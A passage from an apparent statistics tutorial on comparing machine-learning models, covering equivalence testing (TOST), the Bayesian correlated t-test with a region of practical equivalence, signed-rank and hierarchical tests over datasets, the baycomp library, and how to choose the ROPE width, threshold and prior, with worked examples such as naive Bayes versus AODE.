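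The test statistic is typically the largest gap between one candidate and the average of the rest, measured in standard errors. The researcher bootstraps the cases to estimate how large this gap would be by chance. Resampling whole cases preserves the correlation between candidates, so when the models make similar errors, the set is usually smaller than with a Bonferroni correction. The repeated tests need no further correction because, with enough data, they remove the weaker candidates first, and once only equally good ones remain, a test at the 5% level wrongly removes another only 5% of the time.

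Two recent methods are designed for pools that are large compared with the number of cases. In 2024, Tianyu Zhang, Hao Lee and Jing Lei proposed comparing each candidate with a weighted average of the others, with the most weight on the strongest. They compute the weights on separate folds, so each candidate needs only one ordinary normal test. In 2025, Ilmun Kim and Aaditya Ramdas used half of the data to find each candidate's strongest rival and the other half to test the candidate against that rival. Their guarantee holds for any number of candidates and any ties among them. In the 1,000-candidate example, a candidate would have to trail its rival by 0.029 on the second half to be rejected, instead of 0.049 on all the data. But the rival may have looked strongest on the first half by luck, and its lead then tends to disappear on the second.

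All these sets come with the guarantee that if the researcher repeated the whole experiment many times, at least 95% of the resulting sets would contain the best candidate. This guarantee applies to the procedure, so it doesn't mean that each member has a 95% chance of being the best, or that the members are about equally good. A candidate can be much worse than the winner and stay in the set because its score is too noisy to rule it out. A set may therefore be large because many candidates are good or because there are too few data.

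### Can a test show that two models are equivalent?

Supporters of Bayesian methods object to significance tests more broadly. Benavoli and colleagues argue in *Time for a Change* that two classifiers never have exactly the same accuracy, so the null hypothesis is false before the experiment begins. With enough data, even a tiny difference will be significant. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 0.800 and 0.801 and disagree on 6.4% of cases. The difference is about a fifth of a standard error with 2,000 test cases and about four standard errors with a million, although no user would notice a difference of 0.001.

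Their own example is weaker. On a dataset of hepatitis cases, the p-value for naive Bayes against AODE fell from 0.077 with 15 of the cross-validation results to 0.048 with all 100, while the differences stayed within one percentage point. The extra results came from splitting the same cases again, so they show the effect of more computing, not more data. The claim that models are never exactly equal also has exceptions in a large search, where neighbouring settings can produce identical predictions. When models do differ, a researcher can still use a significant result to say which is better, which is informative even if nobody believed they were equal.

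The complaint about non-significant results is harder to dismiss. Across 54 datasets, the corrected t-test found a significant difference between the two algorithms on 19. The other 35 results don't establish that the algorithms are equivalent, because a large p-value can also come from noisy data. Two of these datasets had similar p-values, 0.622 and 0.598, but the differences were concentrated near zero on one and much more spread out on the other, so only the one with differences near zero gives evidence of equivalence.

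Two one-sided tests (TOST) can provide such evidence without Bayesian methods. Drug regulators have long used this procedure to decide whether a generic drug works like the original. The researcher first chooses a margin r, the largest difference that is too small to matter, and then tests the null hypotheses that the true difference is −r or lower and that it is r or higher. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the researcher concludes that the difference lies between −r and r. This is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −r and r. The level needs no correction for running two tests, because both have to reject.

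The single decision tree has an accuracy of 0.803, and the vote of 500 trees has 0.806. If they disagree on 128 of the 2,000 students, with the vote right on 67 and the single tree right on 61, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √128 / 2,000, or 0.0057. The table uses a margin of 0.01 and shows what would happen if larger test sets gave the same proportions.

| Test cases | 90% interval for the difference | p-value for a difference | p-value for equivalence |
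|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −0.006 to 0.012 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | −0.001 to 0.007 | 0.24 | 0.003 |
| 40,000 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.02 | below 0.0001 |

With 2,000 cases, the researcher can't conclude either that the models differ or that they are equivalent. With 10,000, the researcher can conclude that they are equivalent within the margin. With 40,000, the vote is significantly better but still equivalent within the margin, so the college could keep the single tree and know that it gives up at most about half a percentage point.

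The researcher should fix the TOST margin before seeing the scores, since any two models count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. TOST also needs a correction when there are many candidates. To claim that some of 999 candidates are equivalent to a reference model, the researcher would run each pair of tests at a level of 0.05/999. With the same rate of disagreement and a margin of 0.01, that takes about 9,700 cases even for a candidate whose observed difference is zero. If the reference model is the winner, the researcher should also use fresh test data, because the winner's inflated validation score makes the other candidates look further behind than they are.

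## Comparing two models with a posterior and a region of equivalence

Testing whether two models differ and whether they are equivalent takes separate significance tests, but a researcher can answer both questions from one posterior distribution for the difference in performance. The researcher picks r, the largest difference that is too small to matter, and finds the posterior probability that the difference is below −r, from −r to r, or above r. The middle range is the region of practical equivalence, or ROPE. The three probabilities can show that one model is better, that the two are practically equivalent, or that the data don't settle the matter.

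Benavoli and colleagues recommend this approach in *Time for a Change* and describe one test for a single dataset and two for a collection of datasets. Bayesians can also compare models with Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis, such as exact equality, predicts the data than another, such as any difference. Benavoli and colleagues estimate the size of the difference instead, because they consider exact equality implausible.

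### The Bayesian correlated t-test

*A Bayesian approach for comparing cross-validated algorithms on multiple data sets* (Corani and Benavoli, 2015) introduced the test for a single dataset. The test uses the same scores as the corrected t-test. The researcher trains both algorithms on the same folds and subtracts one algorithm's score from the other's in each fold, so ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation give n = 100 differences.

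The test estimates μ, the true mean difference. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) defines μ as the average difference a researcher would get by drawing many new training sets of the same size, training both algorithms on each, and scoring them on a large test set. So μ describes two algorithms at a given amount of training data, not two particular trained models.

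Each observed difference xᵢ is μ plus a normally distributed error vᵢ, and the errors in any two folds have correlation ρ:

xᵢ = μ + vᵢ, with Var(vᵢ) = σ² and Cov(vᵢ, vⱼ) = ρσ² for i ≠ j

The researcher has to choose ρ, because the scores contain no information about it. A positive correlation means that the folds share part of their error, which moves all 100 differences up or down together. One cross-validation shows only one such shift, and it looks exactly like a change in μ. Corani and Benavoli prove this by filling the best-fitting μ and σ into the likelihood, which leaves a function of ρ alone:

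log-likelihood = constant − ½ ln[ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / (1 − ρ) ]

The data affect only the constant, and the fraction grows with ρ. The likelihood is therefore highest at ρ = 0 for any scores and any number of folds.

The test therefore borrows Nadeau and Bengio's approximation and sets ρ to the share of the data used for testing:

ρ = n_te / n_tot

With k folds, ρ is 1/k. Some texts, including the tutorial's discussion of the hierarchical model, give n_te/n_tr instead. That can't be right, because with two folds ρ would equal 1 and the posterior would be infinitely wide. The mistake is easy to make because ρ/(1 − ρ), which appears in the standard error formula, does equal n_te/n_tr.

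Repeated cross-validation also tests the same cases in each repetition, which adds a correlation that the formula ignores. Corani and Benavoli knew of no method that models this correlation.

### From the scores to the posterior

The prior covers both unknowns, μ and σ. Corani and Benavoli use a Normal-Gamma distribution, which combines a normal curve for μ with a gamma distribution for 1/σ². They choose it because the posterior then has the same form and needs no simulation. With one particular setting, called the matching prior, every value of μ is equally plausible in advance. The posterior for μ is then a Student distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, centred on the observed mean difference x̄, with

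scale² = σ̂² × ( 1/n + ρ/(1 − ρ) )

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the n differences.

The formula accounts for the correlation ρ between the differences. The mean of n differences has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, which is larger than σ²/n because the error they share doesn't average out. The shared error also doesn't add to the spread of the differences, so σ̂² is on average only (1 − ρ)σ². Replacing σ² with σ̂²/(1 − ρ) in the variance of the mean gives the formula. The posterior is a Student distribution instead of a normal one because σ is uncertain.

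The test takes five steps:

1. Run both algorithms on the same folds and record the difference in each.
2. Calculate the mean x̄ and the standard deviation σ̂ of the differences.
3. Set ρ = 1/k and calculate the scale, s.
4. Find the probability below the ROPE, T((−r − x̄)/s), and the probability above it, 1 − T((r − x̄)/s), where T is the cumulative Student distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.
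5. Subtract both from 1 to get the probability of practical equivalence.

### A worked example

The comparison of naive Bayes with AODE that gave a corrected t of −3.52 comes from a dataset called anneal. The mean of the 100 differences, naive Bayes minus AODE, is −0.0194, and their standard deviation is 0.01583. With ρ = 0.1,

scale² = 0.01583² × (1/100 + 0.1/0.9) = 0.000251 × 0.121 = 0.0000303

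so the scale is about 0.0055. The tutorial uses a ROPE of one percentage point either way.

| Range of the true difference | Meaning | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.01 | AODE is better by more than a point | 0.954 |
| −0.01 to 0.01 | Practically equivalent | 0.046 |
| Above 0.01 | Naive Bayes is better by more than a point | Less than one in a million |

The edge of the ROPE is 1.71 scale units above the centre of the posterior, and a Student distribution with 99 degrees of freedom has 95.4% of its probability below that point. The 95% highest density interval, which contains the most plausible 95% of values, runs from −0.030 to −0.008.

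The tutorial requires a posterior probability above 0.95 to accept a conclusion, so AODE only just counts as practically better here. With the misprinted formula, ρ would be 1/9 and the probability about 0.945, leaving the comparison undecided.

### What changes is the question

Under the matching prior, the posterior is numerically the same distribution that the corrected t-test uses. The posterior probability that naive Bayes is better than AODE on anneal is 0.00033, half of the two-sided p-value of 0.00065. Corani and Benavoli point out that their test and the one-sided corrected t-test always reach the same decision at the same threshold.

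The ROPE has a counterpart in significance testing too. The 0.046 in the table is also the p-value of a one-sided corrected t-test of the null hypothesis that AODE's true advantage is a point or less. A researcher running that test at the 5% level would conclude that AODE is better by more than a point.

The two numbers are equal, but only the posterior gives the probability of a hypothesis. Researchers usually want that probability. However, it is only as believable as the prior, and under the matching prior an advantage of 50 points is no less plausible than an advantage of one.

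Corani and colleagues consider using two significance tests to show equivalence, with null hypotheses of 0.01 and −0.01, but object that failing to reject either one proves nothing. The objection doesn't apply to TOST, which requires both tests to reject. With the matching prior, requiring a posterior probability above 0.95 that the difference lies in the ROPE is slightly stricter than TOST at the 5% level, because the probabilities on the two sides of the ROPE must add up to less than 0.05, while TOST only requires each to be below 0.05.

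Comparing a single decision tree with a vote of 500 trees illustrates the overlap. Both are trained models scored on one test set, so the calculation needs no ρ. With 2,000 students and a flat prior, the probability is 0.88 that they are equivalent to within a point of accuracy, 0.11 that the vote is better by more than a point, and 0.01 that the single tree is better by more than a point. The TOST p-value was also 0.11. The posterior is easier to use, because a college can weigh a 0.11 chance of losing more than a point of accuracy with the single tree against the benefit of a model it can explain.

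Because the numbers match, a reader can also calculate the posterior from a paper that reports p-values but no posterior. The scale is the mean difference divided by the t-value that corresponds to the p-value. For audiology (p = 0.622), the mean difference was −0.0026, so the scale is about 0.0053 and the probability of practical equivalence is about 0.91. For breast-cancer (p = 0.598), the mean difference was 0.0047, so the scale is about 0.0088 and the probability is about 0.68. Neither probability reaches 0.95.

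### What the test decided in 540 comparisons

Benavoli and colleagues ran both tests on every pair of five classifiers on each of 54 datasets, for 540 comparisons. The classifiers were naive Bayes, AODE, hidden naive Bayes, a decision tree called J48, and grafted J48, a slightly modified version of J48.

| Corrected t-test | Comparisons | Practically different | Practically equivalent | Undecided |
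|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 199 | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant | 341 | 0 | 74 | 267 |

The difference between two models can be statistically significant even when the models are practically equivalent, as in these six comparisons. In the hepatitis comparison, for example, the p-value is 0.048 and AODE's lead of 0.2 points may well be real, but nearly all of the posterior lies inside the ROPE.

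The tutorial reports 222 decisions for the Bayesian test and 199 for the t-test, and describes the Bayesian test as both more cautious and more informative. With the matching prior, both properties come entirely from the ROPE, and one-sided t-tests against the same margins would have reduced the claims of a difference in the same way. The gain in informative results also depends heavily on one pair, J48 and grafted J48, which are nearly the same algorithm and account for 40 of the 74 non-significant comparisons judged equivalent. For the other nine pairs, the test found equivalence in only 34 of 291 non-significant comparisons (12%). The Bayesian test left 318 of the 540 comparisons undecided.

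Neither test adjusts for the number of comparisons. The matching prior doesn't correct for choosing a pair after seeing the scores, so a model that won by luck looks as good in this posterior as in a t-test.

### The Bayesian signed-rank test for many datasets

With many datasets, the usual question is which algorithm would do better on a new dataset of the same kind. The Bayesian signed-rank test addresses this using the mean difference on each dataset, z₁ to z_q. Unlike the Wilcoxon test, which assumes symmetry, it makes no assumption about how these differences are distributed.

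1. Add one made-up dataset with a difference of zero, which serves as the prior. The tutorial gives it half the weight of a real dataset.
2. Draw random weights for all the datasets that add up to 1, from a Dirichlet distribution. Each draw stands for one plausible population of datasets, in which some kinds of dataset are more common than others.
3. Average the differences of every pair of datasets, including each dataset paired with itself, and note whether the average falls below, inside or above the ROPE. Add the product of the two weights to the total for that range.
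4. Record which of the three totals is the largest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The tutorial uses 150,000 draws. The share of draws in which a range had the largest total is the reported probability for that range.

Suppose there are three datasets with differences of −0.05, −0.004 and 0.02, the ROPE is 0.01 either way, and one draw gives them equal weights and the made-up dataset almost none. Of the nine ordered pairs, five average below −0.01, three fall inside the ROPE and one is above it, so the range below the ROPE has the most weight in this draw. A Bayesian sign test, which only counts datasets, would give a three-way tie. Pairing gives large differences more influence, as ranks do in the Wilcoxon test.

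AODE beat naive Bayes by more than a point on 24 of the 54 datasets, lost by more than a point on three, and was within a point of it on the other 27. A sign test with the same prior would therefore lean towards equivalence, with a probability of about 0.69. The signed-rank test instead gives a probability of 0.90 that AODE is practically better, because AODE's wins were often large.

The reported probability is the chance that a win for AODE by more than a point is the most likely of the three outcomes on the next dataset, not the chance that such a win will happen. Corani and colleagues give an example with three draws, in which the probabilities below, inside and above the ROPE are (0.08, 0.90, 0.02), (0.05, 0.67, 0.28) and (1, 0, 0). The ROPE is the most likely outcome in two of the three draws, so the reported probability of equivalence is 0.67, but the average chance that the next dataset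 falls in the ROPE is only 0.52. If every draw gave one algorithm a 60% chance of a practical win, the reported probability would be 1. The guide to the R package scmamp shows how to get the averages, which a researcher should report when the aim is to predict the result on the next dataset.

The test assumes that the datasets are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter (evaluma, *Evaluating a Benchmark from a Bayesian Perspective*). As with the Friedman test, including several runs of the same course would make the result look more certain than it is.

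### A hierarchical model over datasets

The signed-rank test uses only the mean difference on each dataset, so a difference of three points counts the same whether it comes from 50 cases or 50,000.

In 2015, Corani and Benavoli proposed a partial remedy. Their method runs the correlated t-test on each dataset to get the posterior probability that algorithm B is better there. It then treats each dataset as a coin toss that B wins with that probability, and calculates the chance that B wins more than half of the tosses. On the same five classifiers, this method found the same seven significant differences among the ten pairs whether it used the first 27 datasets, the other 27 or all 54. The Wilcoxon test found three in each half and six in all 54. But the coin method's conclusions apply only to the datasets in the study. Without a ROPE, it also found grafted J48 significantly better than J48.

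The hierarchical model of Corani and colleagues extends the conclusions to new datasets. It has three levels:

- Within dataset i, the fold-by-fold differences follow the correlated normal model, with a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for that dataset.
- Across datasets, the means μᵢ follow a Student distribution with centre μ₀, spread σ₀ and ν degrees of freedom. A low ν gives the distribution heavy tails, so one unusual dataset has less influence on the rest.
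- The quantities μ₀, σ₀ and ν have broad priors of their own. The prior for μ₀ is flat from −1 to 1, which suits any score between 0 and 1 but not other scales.

The posterior has no simple formula, so the software simulates draws from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores the plausible combinations of values step by step. For each draw of μ₀, σ₀ and ν, the researcher calculates how much of the Student distribution lies below, inside and above the ROPE, and notes which range holds the most. The reported probability for each range is the share of the 4,000 draws in which it holds the most, and it has the same meaning as in the signed-rank test.

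The model also improves the estimate for each dataset through shrinkage. In a simplified version with normal distributions, the estimate for dataset i is

μ̂ᵢ = w × x̄ᵢ + (1 − w) × average of all the x̄ᵢ, with w = σ₀² / (σ₀² + SEᵢ²)

where SEᵢ is the standard error on that dataset. Suppose the average difference is one point, the true differences have a standard deviation of two points, and two datasets both show a difference of five points. If the standard errors are one point and four points, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the estimates become 4.2 and 1.8 points. The noisier result moves much further towards the average.

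Corani and colleagues tested this with simulated classifiers whose true differences clustered around 0.005 and 0.02. The plain cross-validated means had a root mean squared error of 0.019, even after ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation. The shrunken estimates reduced it to 0.013 with five datasets and 0.011 with 50. The true differences had two separate peaks, so the improvement didn't depend on the model's assumed distribution being correct. The model pools information across datasets for one pair of algorithms, not across the candidates in a search.

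### Where the two tests disagree

The table shows seven of the tutorial's ten pairs of algorithms, compared on all 54 datasets. Each Bayesian result gives the probabilities that the algorithm named first is practically better, that the two are equivalent, and that the other is practically better.

| Pair | Wilcoxon p-value | Bayesian signed-rank | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, AODE | below 0.001 | 0.00 / 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 0.28 / 0.72 |
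| Naive Bayes, hidden naive Bayes | 0.001 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 1.00 |
| Naive Bayes, J48 | 0.46 | 0.23 / 0.00 / 0.77 | 0.20 / 0.01 / 0.79 |
| AODE, hidden naive Bayes | 0.65 | 0.00 / 0.96 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 1.00 / 0.00 |
| AODE, J48 | 0.08 | 0.91 / 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.46 / 0.51 / 0.03 |
| Hidden naive Bayes, J48 | 0.07 | 0.97 / 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.91 / 0.07 / 0.02 |
| J48, grafted J48 | below 0.001 | 0.00 / 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 / 0.00 |

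Two pairs of models have large p-values, but AODE and hidden naive Bayes are practically equivalent, while naive Bayes and J48 almost certainly are not, with a probability of equivalence of 0.01 or less. Naive Bayes and J48 often differ by more than a point, but each performs better on some datasets, and it is unclear which does so more often. A researcher choosing between them should test both on the data at hand.

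The signed-rank test and the hierarchical model disagree most about AODE and J48. The signed-rank test gives a probability of 0.91 that AODE is practically better, while the hierarchical model gives 0.46, with 0.51 for practical equivalence. Benavoli and colleagues attribute such gaps to noise in the cross-validation estimates, which only the hierarchical model takes into account. Noise makes the observed differences more spread out than the true ones, so the signed-rank test puts too many datasets outside the ROPE. The hierarchical model shrinks the noisy differences towards the average, so more of them fall inside the ROPE.

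The tutorial prefers the hierarchical model for this reason, and the argument is sound when the cross-validation results are noisy. But the reported probabilities are not precise to the second decimal. For hidden naive Bayes against J48, the tutorial gives 0.91 and Corani and colleagues give 0.87, although both used ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation on 54 datasets. For naive Bayes against AODE, the tutorial's text puts AODE ahead in almost 100% of the draws, while its table gives 0.72.

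### How often the hierarchical model is right

Corani and colleagues also compared the hierarchical model with the Wilcoxon test in simulations where the truth is known. They used 10 to 50 datasets and repeated each experiment 500 times.

When the typical true difference was zero, the Wilcoxon test wrongly found a difference about 5% of the time, as designed. The hierarchical model never did, and with 50 datasets it found the classifiers equivalent in about 70% of experiments. When the typical true difference was half a point, inside the ROPE, the Wilcoxon test found a significant difference in about 25% of experiments with 50 datasets. The hierarchical model again never found a practical difference, and it found the classifiers equivalent in about 40%.

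Part of this advantage comes from the setup, because the simulated differences followed a Cauchy distribution, which is a Student distribution with one degree of freedom, so the model's assumption was exactly right. The two tests also have different null hypotheses. The Wilcoxon test is correct to report a difference of half a point, though a user may not care about it.

Because the Bayesian test is more cautious, it can miss practical differences that the Wilcoxon test detects. With 50 datasets and typical differences of 1.5 to 3 points, the Wilcoxon test detected the difference more often, especially when it was only just outside the ROPE. Above two points, the two tests performed about equally well.

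A more realistic simulation compared a classification tree with linear discriminant analysis, which separates two classes with a straight boundary, on data from 54 artificial settings. The linear method was better by two points on average, and by more than one point in 65% of the settings. Each run used 36 settings. The hierarchical model gave a practical win for the linear method a probability of at least 0.95 in 27.5% of the runs, and the Wilcoxon test was significant in 28%. In another 44% of the runs, the model made such a win at least three times as probable as either alternative. In 2%, it wrongly favoured equivalence by the same margin.

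### Running the tests

The Python library baycomp implements all of these tests except the coin method. For one dataset, the function `two_on_single` takes the two lists of fold scores. For several datasets, `two_on_multiple` runs the signed-rank test if given one average score per dataset and the hierarchical model if given all the fold scores. According to Anaconda, which distributes the library, the hierarchical test requires pystan, the Python interface to Stan, which must be installed separately.

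Several details can silently change the answer:

- The ROPE is zero unless the researcher sets it, and it has to be on the same scale as the scores. For accuracies between 0 and 1, a ROPE of one percentage point is 0.01. A value of 1 would make every pair equivalent.
- The researcher has to give the number of cross-validation repetitions. According to baycomp's *Classes with tests*, the library divides the number of scores by this number to find the number of folds, and the default is one repetition. With the 100 differences from anneal, forgetting it would make ρ 0.01 instead of 0.1 and the posterior scale 0.0022 instead of 0.0055.
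- In baycomp, "left" means that the model passed first has the higher score. In scmamp, it means that the difference, first minus second, is below the ROPE, so the model passed first has the lower score.
- For an error rate, where lower is better, the researcher has to reverse the reading.

The probability also depends on the choice of test. In baycomp's example with a ROPE of one point, the probability that J48 is practically better than naive Bayes is 0.60 with the sign test and 0.76 with the signed-rank test. The hierarchical model, using ten scores per dataset, gives 0.88 in baycomp's *Shortcut functions*.

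The correlated t-test also assumes that the fold differences are roughly normal. If they aren't, the scmamp guide suggests averaging the scores within each repetition and running the signed-rank test on the averages. This removes the overlap between folds, but the averages are still not independent because all the repetitions use the same cases, so the result will tend to be too confident.

Autorank, a Python package by Steffen Herbold, is aimed at people without statistical training. One function call runs either Demšar's 2006 procedure or the tutorial's Bayesian one, and other functions produce plots, tables and a written report. The scikit-learn documentation has an example, *Statistical comparison of models using grid search*, that compares two models and then every pair of models, using both frequentist and Bayesian methods.

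The correlated t-test takes almost no time because the answer comes from a formula. Benavoli and colleagues report less than a second for one signed-rank comparison and about three minutes for the hierarchical model with 5,400 scores from 54 datasets, both on a standard computer. At these speeds, comparing all 4,560 pairs among 96 candidates would take up to about 76 minutes with the signed-rank test and nine and a half days with the hierarchical model. With 1,000 candidates there are 499,500 pairs, and the hierarchical model would take almost three years on one machine. The tutorial therefore recommends the signed-rank test for hundreds of comparisons.

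## Setting the width of the region, the threshold and the prior

The conclusion of a pairwise Bayesian test depends on the data and on three settings the researcher chooses: the half-width r of the ROPE, the posterior probability needed to make a claim, and the prior.

### How the width changes the verdict

On the anneal dataset, AODE beat naive Bayes by 1.94 points of accuracy on average, and the posterior for the difference has a scale of 0.0055. The table gives the results of the same formula for five widths of the region.

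| r | Probability that AODE is better by more than r | Probability of practical equivalence | Verdict at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.005 | AODE is better |
| 0.01 | 0.954 | 0.046 | AODE is better |
| 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.54 | None |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Equivalent |
| 0.04 | Below 0.001 | Above 0.999 | Equivalent |

The claim that AODE is better holds up to an r of about 0.0103, and the claim of equivalence holds from about 0.0285 upward. A researcher who chose r after seeing the posterior could report either claim from the same 100 scores.

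Fixing r before the search prevents this. A researcher can also report the result for a range of widths, so that readers can apply their own. Kruschke recommends this in his textbook, as quoted in *Bayesian Approaches to Testing a Point (“Null”) Hypothesis*, when the posterior is only moderately narrow and lies near the value being tested. When the posterior is far from that value, every reasonable ROPE leads to the same conclusion.

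### Deriving the width from consequences

The idea behind the ROPE predates the name. According to Daniel Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, Hodges and Lehmann proposed in 1954 to test whether two means differ by more than "the smallest difference of practical interest". To find that difference, the researcher has to ask how large it must be to change what someone would do.

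Suppose a bank scores 50,000 loan applications a year, an extra correct decision is worth $100 on average, and a slower model costs $20,000 a year more to run than a faster one. A gain in accuracy of d is worth 50,000 × $100 × d, or $5 million × d, a year. The slower model therefore pays for itself only if d is above 0.004, which makes 0.004 a defensible r for this bank. A bank with 5,000 applications and the same running costs would need a gain of 0.04, so the same two models could be practically equivalent for the small bank and clearly different for the large one.

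A researcher who knows the costs this precisely may not need a ROPE. If the loss is proportional to the difference in accuracy, the bank should choose by comparing the posterior mean of the difference with 0.004. The ROPE is more useful when a paper has many readers with different costs, or when nobody can estimate what an error costs.

A one-point gain in accuracy also removes a larger share of the errors when accuracy is already high. Going from 60% to 61% removes one error in 40, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of them. On the anneal dataset, the tutorial prints the scores from six of the 100 folds, which average 96.5% for naive Bayes and 98.0% for AODE. The gap is only 1.5 points, but AODE made about 40% fewer errors in those folds. When baseline accuracy varies a lot between datasets, a ROPE defined as a share of the error rate may suit users better. Ten per cent of the error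 rate is 0.04 at an accuracy of 60% and 0.001 at 99%.

The amount of data should not determine the width. Lakens has pointed out that the margin could be the smallest effect a study can reliably detect with the largest sample the researcher is willing to collect. The psychologist John Kruschke objects in his 2018 paper *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation* that this makes the region too wide in small studies and too narrow in large ones. With 100 validation cases, a researcher using this margin could call models equivalent when they differ by ten points.

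### Widths that researchers use

Benavoli and colleagues call their width of 0.01 reasonable for classification and say that other domains may need a different value, but they don't derive 0.01 from any cost.

Peña and Herbold (2025), in *SELU*, compared language models on 22 software-engineering tasks, such as deciding whether a bug report raises a safety concern or estimating how much work a job will take. They used the Bayesian signed-rank test with a ROPE of 0.1 in units of Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, and Kruschke suggests using half of that when nothing is known about real consequences. A standardised width is convenient here because the tasks use different metrics, and a difference of 0.01 in accuracy is not comparable with 0.01 in a percentage error.

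The drawback is that the region's width depends on how much the scores vary. If they have a standard deviation of 0.20 across tasks, a d of 0.1 is a difference of 0.02, but if the standard deviation is 0.05, it is a difference of 0.005. A benchmark with more varied tasks therefore has a wider ROPE, even though its users care about errors just as much. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, object to a similar practice in equivalence testing. They argue that using the observed standard deviation to set the margin makes the test invalid, because a hypothesis can't be defined in terms of the data used to test it.

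Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared methods for finding a concept inside a language model and for altering that concept to change the model's behaviour, on 15 tasks and ten models. They used a ROPE of 0.01 on each metric. A fixed width doesn't change with the data, but the study scores finding and altering a concept separately, and a user may not value a gain of 0.01 equally on both scores.

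Medicine ties the width more closely to risk. According to Kruschke, US guidance for comparing drugs allows the ratio of the two means to be between 0.8 and 1.25, and industry standards use margins of 5% to 10% when the risk is high and 26% to 50% when it is low. Machine learning has no comparable standard, so a paper that uses 0.01 should explain why.

### The threshold as a loss function

The tutorial accepts a conclusion when its posterior probability is above 0.95. This looks like the usual 5% significance level, but it also follows from a table of losses:

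| Decision | Loss if the first model is better | Loss if they are equivalent | Loss if the second model is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that the first is better | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Claim equivalence | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Claim that the second is better | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| No verdict | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a claim has posterior probability p, its expected loss is 20 × (1 − p). This is smaller than 1, the loss from giving no verdict, only when p is above 0.95. On anneal with an r of 0.01, claiming that AODE is better has an expected loss of 20 × 0.046, or 0.92, so making the claim is only slightly better than giving no verdict.

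In general, if a wrong claim has loss L and giving no verdict has loss c, the threshold is 1 − c/L. This gives 0.80 if a mistake is five times as bad as giving no verdict, and 0.99 if it is 100 times as bad. The tutorial also allows 0.90 or 0.80 where the context justifies it. Someone who has to pick a model today can't withhold a verdict and should take the claim with the lowest expected loss. If every mistake has the same loss, that is the most probable claim.

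Different mistakes often lead to different losses. In the college's choice between the single decision tree and the vote of 500 trees, the posterior probabilities were 0.88 for equivalence, 0.11 for the vote and 0.01 for the single tree. None of these reaches 0.95, but the college can still make a sensible decision. If it adopts the single tree because it can explain that model, it loses only if the vote is really better. If L is the loss in that case, the expected loss is 0.11 × L, so adopting the tree now is better than waiting for more data as long as L is less than about nine times the loss from waiting.

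The table also ignores the size of a mistake. Wrongly claiming equivalence costs 20 whether the true difference is 1.1 points or 10.

### Kruschke's interval rule

Kruschke's decision rule uses the 95% highest density interval. The researcher rejects the hypothesis of no difference if the whole interval lies outside the ROPE, accepts it for practical purposes if the whole interval lies inside, and otherwise makes no decision. Schwaferts and Augustin, in *Bayesian Decisions using Regions of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)*, distinguish this from the ROPE-only rule, which, like the tutorial, uses the full posterior.

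The interval for anneal runs from −0.030 to −0.008. With an r of 0.01, part of the interval lies inside the ROPE, so Kruschke's rule is inconclusive, whereas the tutorial's rule favours AODE. Kruschke's rule declares AODE better only when r is below about 0.0085, and declares equivalence only when r is above about 0.0303.

Kruschke's rule is stricter than the tutorial's whenever the posterior is symmetric, as it is in the correlated t-test. If the 95% interval lies entirely beyond one edge of the ROPE, at least 97.5% of the posterior is beyond that edge, while the tutorial requires only 95%. With the matching prior, accepting equivalence under Kruschke's rule is the same as passing TOST at the 2.5% level.

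Kruschke's rule has a further weakness, because its verdict can change with the scale of measurement. Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues (2024), in *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, illustrate this with a hamster trained to smell whether cheese is safe to eat. It is right 32 times out of 47, and its three owners agree that a success rate between 0.47 and 0.53 would count as guessing. They use the same flat prior but report the result on different scales:

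- On the probability scale, the 95% interval runs from 0.542 to 0.800, clear of the ROPE.
- On the log-odds scale, the interval only just misses the ROPE.
- On the odds scale, the interval runs from 1.02 to 3.61 and the ROPE from 0.887 to 1.128. They overlap, so the owner who uses odds reaches no decision.

This happens because the highest density interval contains the values with the highest probability density, which is probability per unit of the scale. Stretching part of the scale spreads the same probability over more units and lowers the density there, so the interval contains different values. Etz and colleagues suggest a quantile interval instead, which leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end and covers the same values on every scale.

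The tutorial's rule avoids the problem because it uses probabilities. The posterior probability that the hamster's success rate is above 0.53 is 0.98 on all three scales. The two kinds of interval also coincide in the correlated t-test because its posterior is symmetric, so the objection matters little there. It matters more for skewed posteriors, such as those for a ratio of two error rates.

### Why many comparisons stay undecided

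The tutorial compared naive Bayes with AODE on 54 datasets. It found AODE practically better on 14 and the two equivalent on seven, which leaves 33 undecided. The undecided results are still informative. On the squash-unstored dataset, for example, AODE was ahead by 5.6 points on average, and the probability is 0.79 that AODE is better by more than a point and 0.13 that naive Bayes is. Someone who has to choose would pick AODE, but they could not have learned from the p-value of 0.30 how likely AODE was to be better.

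If the differences between two models vary too much across folds, the comparison can't show equivalence even when the average difference is exactly zero. With ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, the scale of the posterior is 0.348 times the standard deviation of the fold differences, so 95% of the posterior can fit inside a ROPE of 0.01 only if that standard deviation is below about 0.0145. On the anneal dataset it is 0.0158, so the probability of equivalence could not have exceeded 0.93.

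Repeating the cross-validation more often would raise that limit only to about 0.94, because the folds still share training data. The researcher needs more cases, a wider ROPE or a lower threshold. The researcher can do this calculation before the full experiment, using a rough standard deviation from a small pilot comparison.

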